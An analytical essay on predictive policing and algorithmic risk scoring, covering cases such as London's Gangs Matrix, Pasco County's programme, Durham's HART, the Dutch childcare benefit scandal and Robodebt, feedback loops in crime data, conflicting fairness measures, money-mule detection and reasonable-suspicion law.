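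In November 2022 the Metropolitan Police settled a case brought by Liberty, a civil liberties group, and accepted that it had run the Gangs Violence Matrix unlawfully. The force still called such tools "essential in protecting the public" in *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022). It later removed nearly two-thirds of the people on the Matrix (Computer Weekly, *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*) and closed it in February 2024.

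Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, scores people by the violence police link them to, giving more weight to more serious offences. The Metropolitan Police's *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals* presents it as a way to focus scarce officers, and to find people whom criminals are exploiting and steer them away from crime. In March 2024 it covered 1,413 people. Ffrench and Whitfield, who both worked on the case against the Matrix, accept that the new tool is more systematic, removes people after a time and keeps its data within the force, but they still call it discriminatory because 67% of the people on it are Black. Amnesty objects that it can include suspects who have never committed a crime.

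Neither London tool calculated the probability that a person would offend. A harm score adds up the harm a person has done in the past, and officers who use it to decide whom to watch are assuming that the pattern will continue. That is often a reasonable assumption about violence, but the force could test it by publishing how many of the people it lists commit a violent offence in the following year, alongside the figure for similar people it doesn't list.

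The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, scored people on their criminal histories, and deputies repeatedly visited those it expected to offend again. A separate list covered schoolchildren whom the office treated as potential future offenders. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff's Office Agrees To End 'Predictive Policing' Program That Targeted Students*, getting one D grade in a semester or having been the victim of certain crimes was enough to put a pupil "at risk".

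Robert Jones, whose son was on the list of likely offenders, told FOX 13 that deputies came to the house hundreds of times in a year (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*). They arrested the son 16 times and Jones six times. Darlene Deegan, whose adult son was addicted to opioids, received $3,000 in fines for minor breaches of local property rules (Reason, *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024). The Institute for Justice (2021), which sued the county on behalf of Deegan, Jones and others, quoted a former deputy who said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

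The sheriff's office defended the programme by pointing to a fall in burglaries and thefts. The Tampa Bay Times, which exposed the programme in 2020, found similar falls in neighbouring areas. *Case Closed*, Wilson's (2024) report for the Institute for Justice, says that in December 2024, just before the trial, the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations and promised never to revive the programme. The plaintiffs received $105,000. More accurate scores would not have made these visits lawful, because the office was punishing families for crimes it only expected.

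### Using scores to offer help

A false positive does much less harm when it leads to a job offer instead of a visit from deputies. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, built a model to identify people for this kind of help. It uses 20 years of Chicago police records and over 1,400 features to estimate a person's risk of getting shot in the next 18 months. They chose to predict victimization rather than arrests for shootings because gunshot wounds are a more reliable record. Many shootings lead to no arrest, and if police investigate some groups more than others, a model trained on arrests will predict whom police arrest rather than who shoots.

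Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest scores became shooting victims within 18 months, 106 times the rate for the whole city. That is very good accuracy for such a rare event, but about 83% of the 500 did not become victims, and the group accounted for only about 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims in that period. Heller and colleagues calculate that a programme that halved these people's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person. They warn against using the scores to direct law enforcement.

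Finding a programme that works is harder than predicting who will offend. An earlier version of the model helped choose men for READI Chicago, which offered paid work and therapy for 18 months. In a randomised trial, READI did not significantly reduce the main combined measure of serious violence, although men who were offered a place had fewer arrests for shootings and homicides.

From 2016, police in Durham, in northern England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to rate people in custody as low, moderate or high risk of offending in the next two years, with "high" reserved for serious offences. The rating could determine whether a suspect received help or a criminal charge. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* explains that researchers built HART by training a random forest on 104,000 past custody records. A random forest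 contains hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about matters such as age and past offences. Each tree assigns the person a category, and the most common category becomes the rating.

People with a moderate rating could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme, and avoid prosecution if they completed it, but people with a high rating could not. Durham's police considered it worse to underrate a dangerous person than to overrate a harmless one, so the developers tuned the model to give more high ratings than it would have if both errors counted equally. A "high" rating therefore did not mean that a serious offence was more likely than not, and some people probably lost the chance to join Checkpoint because of this choice.

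*Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART put 53.8% of people in the right risk category, compared with 52.2% for custody officers. The gap was wider for low-risk ratings. Of the people HART rated low risk, 78.8% did not reoffend, compared with 66.5% of those the officers rated low risk. Geoffrey Barnes, who led the study, also argued that a model is more consistent than officers, but said that it should never replace an officer's judgement.

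Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* compares HART's 53.8% accuracy to flipping a coin. That is too harsh, because random guessing among three categories would be right only a third of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome would be right more often than that, and a model should have to beat this simple rule. Fair Trials also found that the tool had used commercial postcode profiles with labels such as "Asian Heritage". The police said they stopped using HART in September 2020 because keeping it accurate, lawful and ethical took too many resources. By then it had made over 22,000 assessments of 12,200 people.

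### Research on who will kill

Britain's Ministry of Justice has studied whether it could predict homicide. Its project began in January 2023 and set out to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", according to Desmarais (2025). It became public in April 2025 through documents that Statewatch, a civil liberties charity, obtained under freedom of information law.

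Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected markers of mental illness, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power". GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers* reports that officials have insisted they used data only on people with at least one conviction. Both accounts may be true, if the police shared more data than the researchers used.

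The Ministry of Justice told Statewatch that the work was only research and would not affect anyone's treatment. It wanted to know whether newer methods and local police data would improve on its existing predictors, which use logistic regression. That is a legitimate question, and the new methods and data may bring no improvement. But the project documents also mention "future operationalisation", and the ministry already gives judges and probation officers reoffending risk scores.

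Homicide is so rare that even a tool that works would mostly flag people who will not kill anyone, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose that 50 people in a database of 500,000 will kill someone in the next few years, and that a tool finds 40 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would wrongly flag about 5,000 people, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A probation officer might find a flag useful as a reason to look more closely at someone already under supervision, but it could not justify locking anyone up.

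### The record on benefit fraud

Police have published little about scores that predict who will commit fraud. Benefit agencies have a longer record, and governments have investigated the worst failures in detail.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on their own estimates of their income and hours of care. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate which applications were wrong. It learned from old applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show them why a score was high. One of its features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority later ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. (SyRI, which a Dutch court stopped in 2020, was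 a different system.)

Most of the harm came from how officials treated parents after the model flagged them. Officials stopped payments and demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Parents could also be accused without the model, since investigators pursued whole groups who used the same childminding agency. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation of at least €30,000.

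Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to make findings of fraud without human involvement. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud and demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount. The state seized wages and tax refunds to collect the debt. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS made automatically between 2013 and 2015, it reversed 93% of them. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

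From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income, without predicting anything. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told the benefit agency. Suppose a student honestly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits, then found a job and earned A$1,500 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The scheme would average this to A$750 a fortnight and treat the student as having hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. The student would then have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

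Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging recipients' annual income across fortnights. The government had no legal basis for this. It claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people and settled a class action in 2021. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, made a similar mistake when it spread a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter.

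A ban on predicting who will commit fraud might have stopped the Dutch model, but it would not have applied to Robodebt, and probably not to MiDAS. Those systems produced claims about the past that anyone could have checked against a payslip. But all these agencies took money from people before establishing the facts and left them to prove their innocence. Human review did not prevent this in the Netherlands, because the reviewers could not see why the model had flagged someone.

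### Suspected mules: recorded or predicted?

The Dutch tax authority also kept a list of about 270,000 people with signs of possible fraud, many of whom did not know they were on it. Each entry recorded a past suspicion, but officials also used it to decide how to treat the person later. Registries of suspected money mules raise the same problem.

An entry in such a registry can support the claims that an account received stolen money, that its holder knew the money was stolen, and that the holder will do it again. Payment records can settle the first claim. The second is much harder to prove, since some mules are themselves victims of a fake job offer. The third is a prediction. India's Suspect Registry, which collects identifiers from fraud complaints, mostly records suspicions that an account received stolen money, but a bank that refuses someone a new account because of an entry is acting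 on the prediction that they will do it again.

The purpose of the list therefore matters more than its contents. Police are recording past conduct when they use an entry to trace last week's money, but they are predicting when they use it to limit what a person can do next year, even if no software has calculated a score. Singapore's restrictions on mules do both, because they cover convicted mules and suspects who police think may help scammers again. The distinction could also decide whether a law such as the EU's ban on some individual predictions applies to a registry.

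Unlike recorded facts, predictions go out of date, as Chicago's scores did when nobody updated them for more than two years, so a restriction based on a prediction should expire unless police have new evidence. Singapore's new law sets a limit of three years, but the government has not published evidence on how often money mules offend again. Singapore's police could count how many of the people they warned in the year before the restrictions began in October 2025 later received stolen money again. If few did, three years would be hard to justify for a first-time mule.

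## Bias in crime data and how it feeds on itself

Every crime record depends on what victims report, what officers notice and what the police decide to write down. Even a count of money mules who reoffend would include only those who were caught. A tool trained on these records learns the habits of victims and police as well as the pattern of crime.

### Three meanings of bias

When people call a predictive tool biased, they may mean that its records misstate crime, that its errors fall more heavily on some groups, or that police give some groups more attention. Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose two districts have 100 burglaries each, but victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. The records are biased even if police never use them. Now suppose the records are complete and one district has three times as many burglaries as the other. Sending three times as many patrols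 there would not be an error, but innocent people in that district would still meet the police more often. A tool could also give two groups equal attention by flagging 50 people in each, but be wrong about 10 people in one group and 30 in the other.

Better data would correct the under-reporting of burglaries, but it would not help innocent residents of a district that really has more crime, because the dispute there is about how much policing people should accept to keep their neighbours safe.

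A crime can be missing from police records because the victim did not report it or because the police did not record the report. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research from Kensington that found police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, and that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Police forces rarely release the information needed to tell the two causes apart.

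Researchers can look for suspicious gaps in crime reporting without knowing the true amount of crime. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of areas that have similar crime records. An unusual pattern can show auditors where to look first, but not how many crimes are missing or why.

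### The feedback loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls that stands for the police records. Each red ball is a crime recorded in district A, and each black ball is one recorded in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. They record nothing in the other district that day.

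Suppose the two districts have equal crime, so the officer is equally likely to find one in either, but the records happen to start with two crimes in A and one in B. The officer goes to A with probability 2/3, so the next recorded crime also comes from A with probability 2/3. That would make the records 3 to 1 and raise A's share to 3/4. If the next crime comes from B instead, the records will be 2 to 2 and A's share will be 1/2. A's expected share is therefore

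(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. The same happens at every later step. If a of the n records are from A, the expected share after the next one is

(a/n) × (a + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − a/n) × a/(n + 1) = a/n.

On average, district A will get two-thirds of the patrols for ever, although half would be right. New data do not correct this share, because they reflect where the police have looked. If the police had chosen the district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would have evened out.

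Individual runs of the process vary a lot. With starting records of 2 and 1, A's long-run share of patrols follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, so the probability that it is below x is x², and B ends up with most of the patrols in a quarter of runs. With starting records of 200 and 100, nearly every run stays within about five percentage points of two-thirds, so a longer history makes the mistake more stable.

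The result is worse when true crime rates differ. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get 52% of the patrols (11/21), but Ensign and colleagues prove that it will eventually get all of them. When patrols are split evenly, 52% of new records come from B. Sending B 52% of the patrols then raises its share of new records to 55%, which draws still more patrols to B.

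This process can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records and we ignore chance, the police would need about 300,000 records before B had two-thirds of them. The process is much faster when the software discards old records, as PredPol does, because the evenly split early records soon drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug crime data from two districts of Oakland, California. The busier district should have received 57% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

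Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If these reports count as much as the crimes officers find, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, district B would settle at 54% instead of 52%. These errors are small, but both figures depend on residents of the two districts reporting the same share of crimes. In simulations with PredPol's formula, runaway feedback remained a risk even with many reports.

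Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that officers find on patrol. Police would keep each record from district A with a probability equal to district B's current share of patrols, and each record from B with a probability equal to A's share. If A has two-thirds of the patrols, they keep one-third of the records from A and two-thirds of those from B. Since 2/3 × 1/3 equals 1/3 × 2/3, both districts add records at the same rate when their crime rates are equal, and A's share of patrols drifts towards a half. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, new records come in at a ratio of 10 to 11, which matches the crime rates. Police can make this change without altering the prediction software, and they should keep all reports from residents.

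The remedy discards more than half of the finds in this example. Police could instead keep every find and give it less weight where they patrol more. Both versions correct only for the number of patrols. If officers search people more aggressively in A than in B, each patrol in A will still produce more records for the same amount of crime.

### Drug records in Oakland

The urn model was a response to an earlier study of Oakland, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug use, which health surveys also cover. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national drug survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics. The estimates were fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common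 in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a further test, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The software then predicted that crime would be increasingly concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

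PredPol's defenders objected that the company does not predict drug crime or use arrest data. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum replied that the records also included drug incidents without an arrest. The study used drug crime because independent data were available for comparison, and Lum argued that the same problem would affect any data that cover some neighbourhoods better than others. Drug users may also live in one place and buy or use drugs in another, but about 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors.

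The Oakland study is strong evidence that drug records can reflect actual drug use very poorly. It is much weaker evidence about burglary, because burglary victims have a reason to call the police, whereas drug possession usually enters the records because an officer went looking for it. The size of the feedback effect also depends on the assumed 20% increase.

### Unlawful policing and unequal attention

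Some police records are tainted by unlawful policing as well as incomplete. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive tools around the time that investigators or courts were dealing with corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing there. In nine of them, data from the period of unlawful policing were available to the predictive system. Chicago fed such data directly into its system.

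False records can make a forecast too high or too low. In New York, some commanders under pressure to reduce serious crime persuaded victims not to file complaints, while some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. A tool trained on the resulting records would predict too little serious crime and too much drug crime. Richardson and colleagues showed that this risk exists but did not measure how much it changed any forecast.

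The best evidence on where deployed software sent police comes from an unsecured PredPol archive that journalists found online. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of them, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four and of most Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a disproportionate share of low-income households.

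The predictions were clearly distributed unequally, but The Markup had no independent count of crime, so it could not test whether they were wrong. It also could not establish what officers did with most of them. In 11 departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found a similar pattern. It estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions less accurate. The company did not adopt the change, and its chief executive told The Markup that doing so would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

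The best defence of unequal patrols is that poor neighbourhoods often suffer more crime, so distributing patrols equally would leave their residents with less protection. But this argument holds only if the records show where people become victims and the patrols help residents. Any assessment must also include the harm from extra stops and arrests, on which the evidence is mixed.

### Effects on arrests

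*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests in the Los Angeles trial, in which each day was randomly assigned either the algorithm's maps or the analysts'. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested on the two kinds of day (p = 0.70).

Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the predicted boxes on days when the algorithm chose them. Those boxes also had more crime, and the arrest rate per crime did not rise. It fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the Foothill division and hardly changed in the other two divisions.

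These results are evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests in Los Angeles more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. They cannot show that arrests were fair, because the analysts' maps may have been just as unequal. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial was also a poor test for feedback loops, because officers switched between the two kinds of map and any slow change in the crime records would have affected both. The software used reported burglaries and car crime, and the researchers were pessimistic about tools that use arrests or personal information. The researchers had an interest in the result, since PredPol's founders were among them.

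In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) compared the map boxes that PredPol sent to police with similar places that it did not send. In November 2019, an unnamed large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the software's data. Officers began to receive a new set of boxes, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. Jabri could therefore see what happened in places that the old version still selected but officers no longer received.

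Delivering a box to police reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime moved to nearby streets. But it widened racial gaps in arrests. The gap for serious violence grew because police arrested fewer white people, and there was some evidence that they arrested more Black people for traffic incidents.

The two studies are compatible because the Los Angeles trial compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri measured the effect of sending police to a box at all. An algorithm may be no worse than an analyst and still send officers to places where their discretion harms Black residents more. Jabri's method is less secure than random assignment because it depends on the old and new boxes being comparable, but Jabri's question is closer to the one residents would ask.

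### When victims do not call the police

Many developers respond to the feedback argument by using only crimes that victims report. This excludes most crimes that officers discover themselves, but the software still depends on which victims are willing to call the police. American survey figures from 2018 suggest that victims reported 63% of robberies, 38% of simple assaults and only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

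In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated how uneven crime reporting affects predictive policing in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a 2014 survey in which the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. They generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey and deleted those that victims would not have reported. They then trained one model similar to PredPol's on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones, and had each choose the 50 one-kilometre squares it rated most dangerous each day.

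The model with full data predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. In Usaquén, which had the city's highest rate of victimisation and its lowest rate of reporting, the model with only reported crimes predicted 20.4% of the true number. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126.1%. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot.

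The simulation included no police patrols, so a feedback loop did not cause the bias. A simple moving average produced similar errors, which suggests that the errors came from the data rather than the formula.

To correct for underreporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This gave roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. If three crimes happen in a Usaquén square and the reporting rate is 13%, there is a 66% chance that the police hear about none of them, and dividing zero by 13% still gives zero. Police would need a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough to provide one.

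The bias sometimes runs opposite to what critics expect. Bogotá's districts with low reporting rates lost patrols, so their residents would mainly complain of neglect. Black Americans also do not always report crime at lower rates. In one study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations.

### Comparing software with hot spot maps in Baltimore

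Police who give up predictive software will usually go back to maps of past crime, which use the same records. Semsar and colleagues compared the fairness of the two approaches, as well as their accuracy, in their 300-day Baltimore simulation. They measured how evenly officers were spread between majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods, and how well each neighbourhood's share of officers matched its share of crime. A neighbourhood with 4% of the officers and 2% of the crime is over-policed by the second measure.

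The PredPol-style model had the smallest racial gap in officers' average share in five of the eight settings, and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. Hot spot maps based on a long history usually had the largest gaps. Averaged over the simulation, the predictive model was therefore fairer and more accurate than the maps that would probably replace it.

But the PredPol-style model's bias also grew faster by most of the measures. The mismatch between policing and crime across neighbourhoods worsened in all eight settings with that model, in six with maps based on one month of crimes, and in three with maps based on a longer history. The ranking might have changed if the simulation had run for several years.

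The direction of the bias depended on the crimes in the data. When Semsar and colleagues used only aggravated assaults, the models mostly over-policed Black neighbourhoods. When they used all crimes, the PredPol-style model mostly over-policed white neighbourhoods such as Canton and Mount Vernon. Racial fairness was not consistently related to accuracy, whereas the Indianapolis researchers had to give up some accuracy to reduce the gap.

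Bogotá's results help to explain a weakness in Baltimore's. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's crime records as if they contained every crime, then assumed that residents of every neighbourhood report 40% of crimes, so their simulation could not detect bias from unequal reporting. The Baltimore study is still the most useful comparison, because it compares predictive software with the ordinary alternative instead of an ideal distribution of police.

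### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect records and no feedback loop, police could disagree about what makes a tool fair, because common measures of fairness conflict when groups have different base rates. The table uses invented figures for a tool that searches for mule accounts in two groups of 2,000 accounts. In both groups, the tool catches 80% of mule accounts and flags 5% of innocent ones.

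| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mule accounts | 200 (10%) | 100 (5%) |
| Mules caught | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 90 of 1,800 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Share of all accounts flagged | 12.5% | 8.75% |
| Precision | 64% | 46% |

An innocent customer has the same 5% risk of being flagged in either group, so the tool looks fair. But almost two thirds of the flags in group A are right, compared with fewer than half in group B. An investigator who trusts all flags equally will treat flagged customers in group B unfairly.

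To raise precision in group B to 64% and still catch 80 mules, the bank would have to cut the number of innocent accounts it flags there from 95 to 45, or 2.4% of the group's innocent accounts. Innocent customers in group A would then be about twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. If the bank instead flagged the same share of accounts in both groups, it would have to miss more mules in A or flag more innocent people in B.

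A better algorithm would make the gaps smaller, but it would have to be perfect to remove them. The earlier formula for precision can be rearranged to give the false positive rate:

f = r × b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p

Here r is the recall, b the base rate and p the precision. If two groups have the same r and p but different b, they must also have different f, unless the tool makes no false flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, pointed out this conflict in scores that estimate whether defendants will reoffend. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports tests on four standard datasets in which existing corrections moved unfairness from one measure to another without removing it.

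The choice between false positive rate and precision should depend on what happens after a flag. If the bank freezes the account at once, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures an innocent customer's risk of losing access to their money. If a flag only starts a review, precision matters more to the reviewer, who needs to know how likely the flag is to be correct. Banks that do both should report both figures for each group.

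Developers of fraud tools sometimes argue that a fairness test must allow for real differences in fraud rates between groups. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025), which tests card-fraud detection with customers grouped by continent, makes this argument. The argument is reasonable as long as the differences are real. If investigators found more mules in group A because they had searched it twice as hard, the gap between 10% and 5% in the table would come from the uneven search, and the calculation would make the resulting bias look justified.

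### Does the problem carry over to fraud?

Fraud tools learn from victims' reports and from the alerts that banks investigate. Victims' reports weaken the feedback loop, as residents' calls do in the urn model, because a victim can name the account that received the money whether or not the bank was watching it. Bank alerts work like patrols. If investigators examine only the accounts that a model flags, they will find mules only among those accounts, and the next version of the model will learn to flag the same kind of customer. A bank can break this loop by also investigating a small random sample of unflagged accounts.

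Unequal reporting probably matters as much for fraud as it did in Bogotá. Some victims do not report fraud because they are ashamed, do not know whom to tell or do not trust the police. A difference in reporting can produce a larger difference in the chance of an investigation. Suppose that a scammer uses one account to receive money from five people, and investigators look at an account only after two victims have reported it. If each victim has a 30% chance of reporting, the chance of an investigation is 47%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 8%, so a threefold difference in reporting leads to an almost sixfold difference in the chance of an investigation.

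The harm falls on different people than in street policing, though. Too many burglary reports from one district can bring extra patrols to everyone who lives there. But the victim of an online fraud and the holder of the mule account may live in different countries, so a group that reports less fraud mainly loses protection itself. Which group comes under suspicion depends more on the account features the model uses than on who reports.

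Some of those features can stand in for nationality. The Dutch tax authority used citizenship directly in its childcare benefit model, but a bank could get a similar result without it. International anti-money laundering guidance treats a new account held by a foreign customer as a warning sign. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) points out that international students and temporary residents often have new accounts and send money across borders for ordinary reasons. If the bank deleted nationality from its data, account age and foreign transfers would still partly reveal it.

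Poverty could have a similar effect. If money leaves an account soon after it arrives, software may treat that as a sign of a money mule, but people with no savings also spend their wages quickly. Because criminals recruit people who need cash, poverty may help predict who is a mule and still be an unfair basis for suspicion.

Multerer and colleagues distinguish two ways a customer's country can affect whether a model flags their account: directly, or through behaviour that differs between countries. In an invented example, a model flags 3% of foreign accounts and 1% of domestic ones. If it would flag 1.6% of accounts that were labelled foreign but behaved like domestic ones, 0.6 points of the gap come directly from the label and the other 1.4 from behaviour. Multerer and colleagues usually regard the direct part as unfair and the behavioural part as possibly acceptable. That is too lenient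 if the behaviour is something like sending money to parents abroad, which is common among migrants and is weak evidence of crime.

They tested the method on about 5 million artificial transactions, to which they added a country and a measure of activity for each account. The models whose accuracy improved most with this extra information also tended to have the largest fairness violations. Because the transactions and country effects were artificial, the result shows how a bank could test its model, but not how real banks treat foreign customers.

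*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) tested a card fraud model for bias. It used postcodes to estimate customers' ethnicity and found no significant differences between groups in the influence of the model's ten most important features. But it did not compare how often customers in each group were wrongly flagged, and error rates can differ even when the same features are influential in both groups. Card fraud is also an easier case, because the customer is usually the victim, whereas the holder of a suspected mule account is a suspect.

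There is little direct evidence on whether fraud tools are biased. Multerer and colleagues describe fairness research on money-laundering detection as limited, and no bank or police force appears to have published false positive rates for mule detection by nationality or income. The evidence from street policing is a good reason to look for bias in these tools, but it cannot show that they are biased.

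Banks could measure much of this themselves. Because nearly all accounts are legitimate, a group's false positive rate is almost the same as the share of its accounts that are wrongly flagged. If a bank wrongly flagged 500 of its 100,000 student accounts and 1,000 of a million others, students would be five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. To estimate how many flags were wrong, the bank would have to investigate a random sample of flagged accounts from each group. Banks usually know a customer's age and nationality, but they would have to estimate ethnicity from postcodes, as the card-fraud study did, which would make smaller differences between ethnic groups hard to detect.

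## When an algorithm's flag counts as suspicion

Even if a bank knows its error rates for every group, it must still decide what to do about a flagged customer. Police face the same decision about a flagged driver, but the law usually requires them to have reasonable suspicion before they stop someone. Courts developed that standard for officers who had watched the person themselves.

### Reasonable suspicion in America and England

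The US Supreme Court set the standard for police stops based on suspicion in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A detective had watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking into its window, about a dozen times in all, and suspected they were planning a robbery. The Court held that police may briefly stop someone if they can point to "specific and articulable facts", but not on a hunch. The facts can fall well short of making a crime more likely than not. The Court has never set a minimum probability, and it tells judges to weigh all the circumstances together.

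Those circumstances can include generalisations about places and groups, but police need something else as well. In 1979 the Court ruled that officers could not stop a man just for being in an area known for drugs. In 2000 it accepted a stop in a high-crime area because the man also ran away when he saw the police. Border Patrol agents may not stop a car only because the people in it look Mexican, but since 1975 they have been allowed to count appearance as one factor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated that rule in September 2025, when the Court lifted a lower court's limits on immigration stops in Los Angeles.

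In England and Wales, police need "reasonable grounds for suspicion" for most searches of people and vehicles. Code A, the official code of practice, requires the officer to have a genuine suspicion and an objective basis for it. The code limits the use of group characteristics much more strictly than American law does. Officers may not count someone's race, age or past convictions, even alongside other factors, unless they have a description of a particular suspect. They also may not rely on a generalisation that some kinds of people are more likely to commit crime. The code makes an exception for reliable intelligence that members of a gang habitually carry weapons or drugs and wear something distinctive.

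Under a separate power in English law, police can search anyone in an area for weapons, without suspecting them individually, if an officer of at least inspector's rank reasonably believes that serious violence may happen there. If an inspector relied on a forecast from the government's planned crime map, police could therefore search everyone on a street. Police can also stop a car without suspicion, but they need suspicion to search it.

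The two systems differ again when one officer acts on another's information. American courts often consider the combined knowledge of several officers. Lexipol's *Torry v. City of Chicago* describes a 2019 appeal over a stop that none of the officers remembered or had written up. The court still treated them as knowing about the earlier events and the suspect's description. English judges ask what the arresting officer had in mind, and an order from a superior does not by itself give reasonable grounds for suspicion. But the Court of Appeal accepted in 2001 that an entry on the Police National Computer could give an officer those grounds. An English officer could probably rely on a flag that explains what the driver is suspected of, but would have a weaker legal basis for acting on a bare instruction to stop the car.

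### Why American courts will probably accept flags

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argued in *Policing by Numbers* (2014) that the American standard for suspicion is flexible enough to accommodate algorithmic predictions. A judge who weighs all the circumstances can count a flag as one of them, and an officer can easily add their own observations.

The Supreme Court's older cases support Joh. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents stopped a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for two plane tickets, flown 20 hours round trip between Honolulu and Miami to spend 48 hours in Miami, and checked no luggage. None of this is illegal, and the agents were working from a profile of drug couriers. The Court upheld the stop and said the profile did not make the facts any less suspicious. Such a profile is a rough scoring model, with features but no published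 weights. In 2020 the Court also upheld a stop that a deputy made because a database showed the truck's owner had a revoked licence, although the deputy had not seen who was driving.

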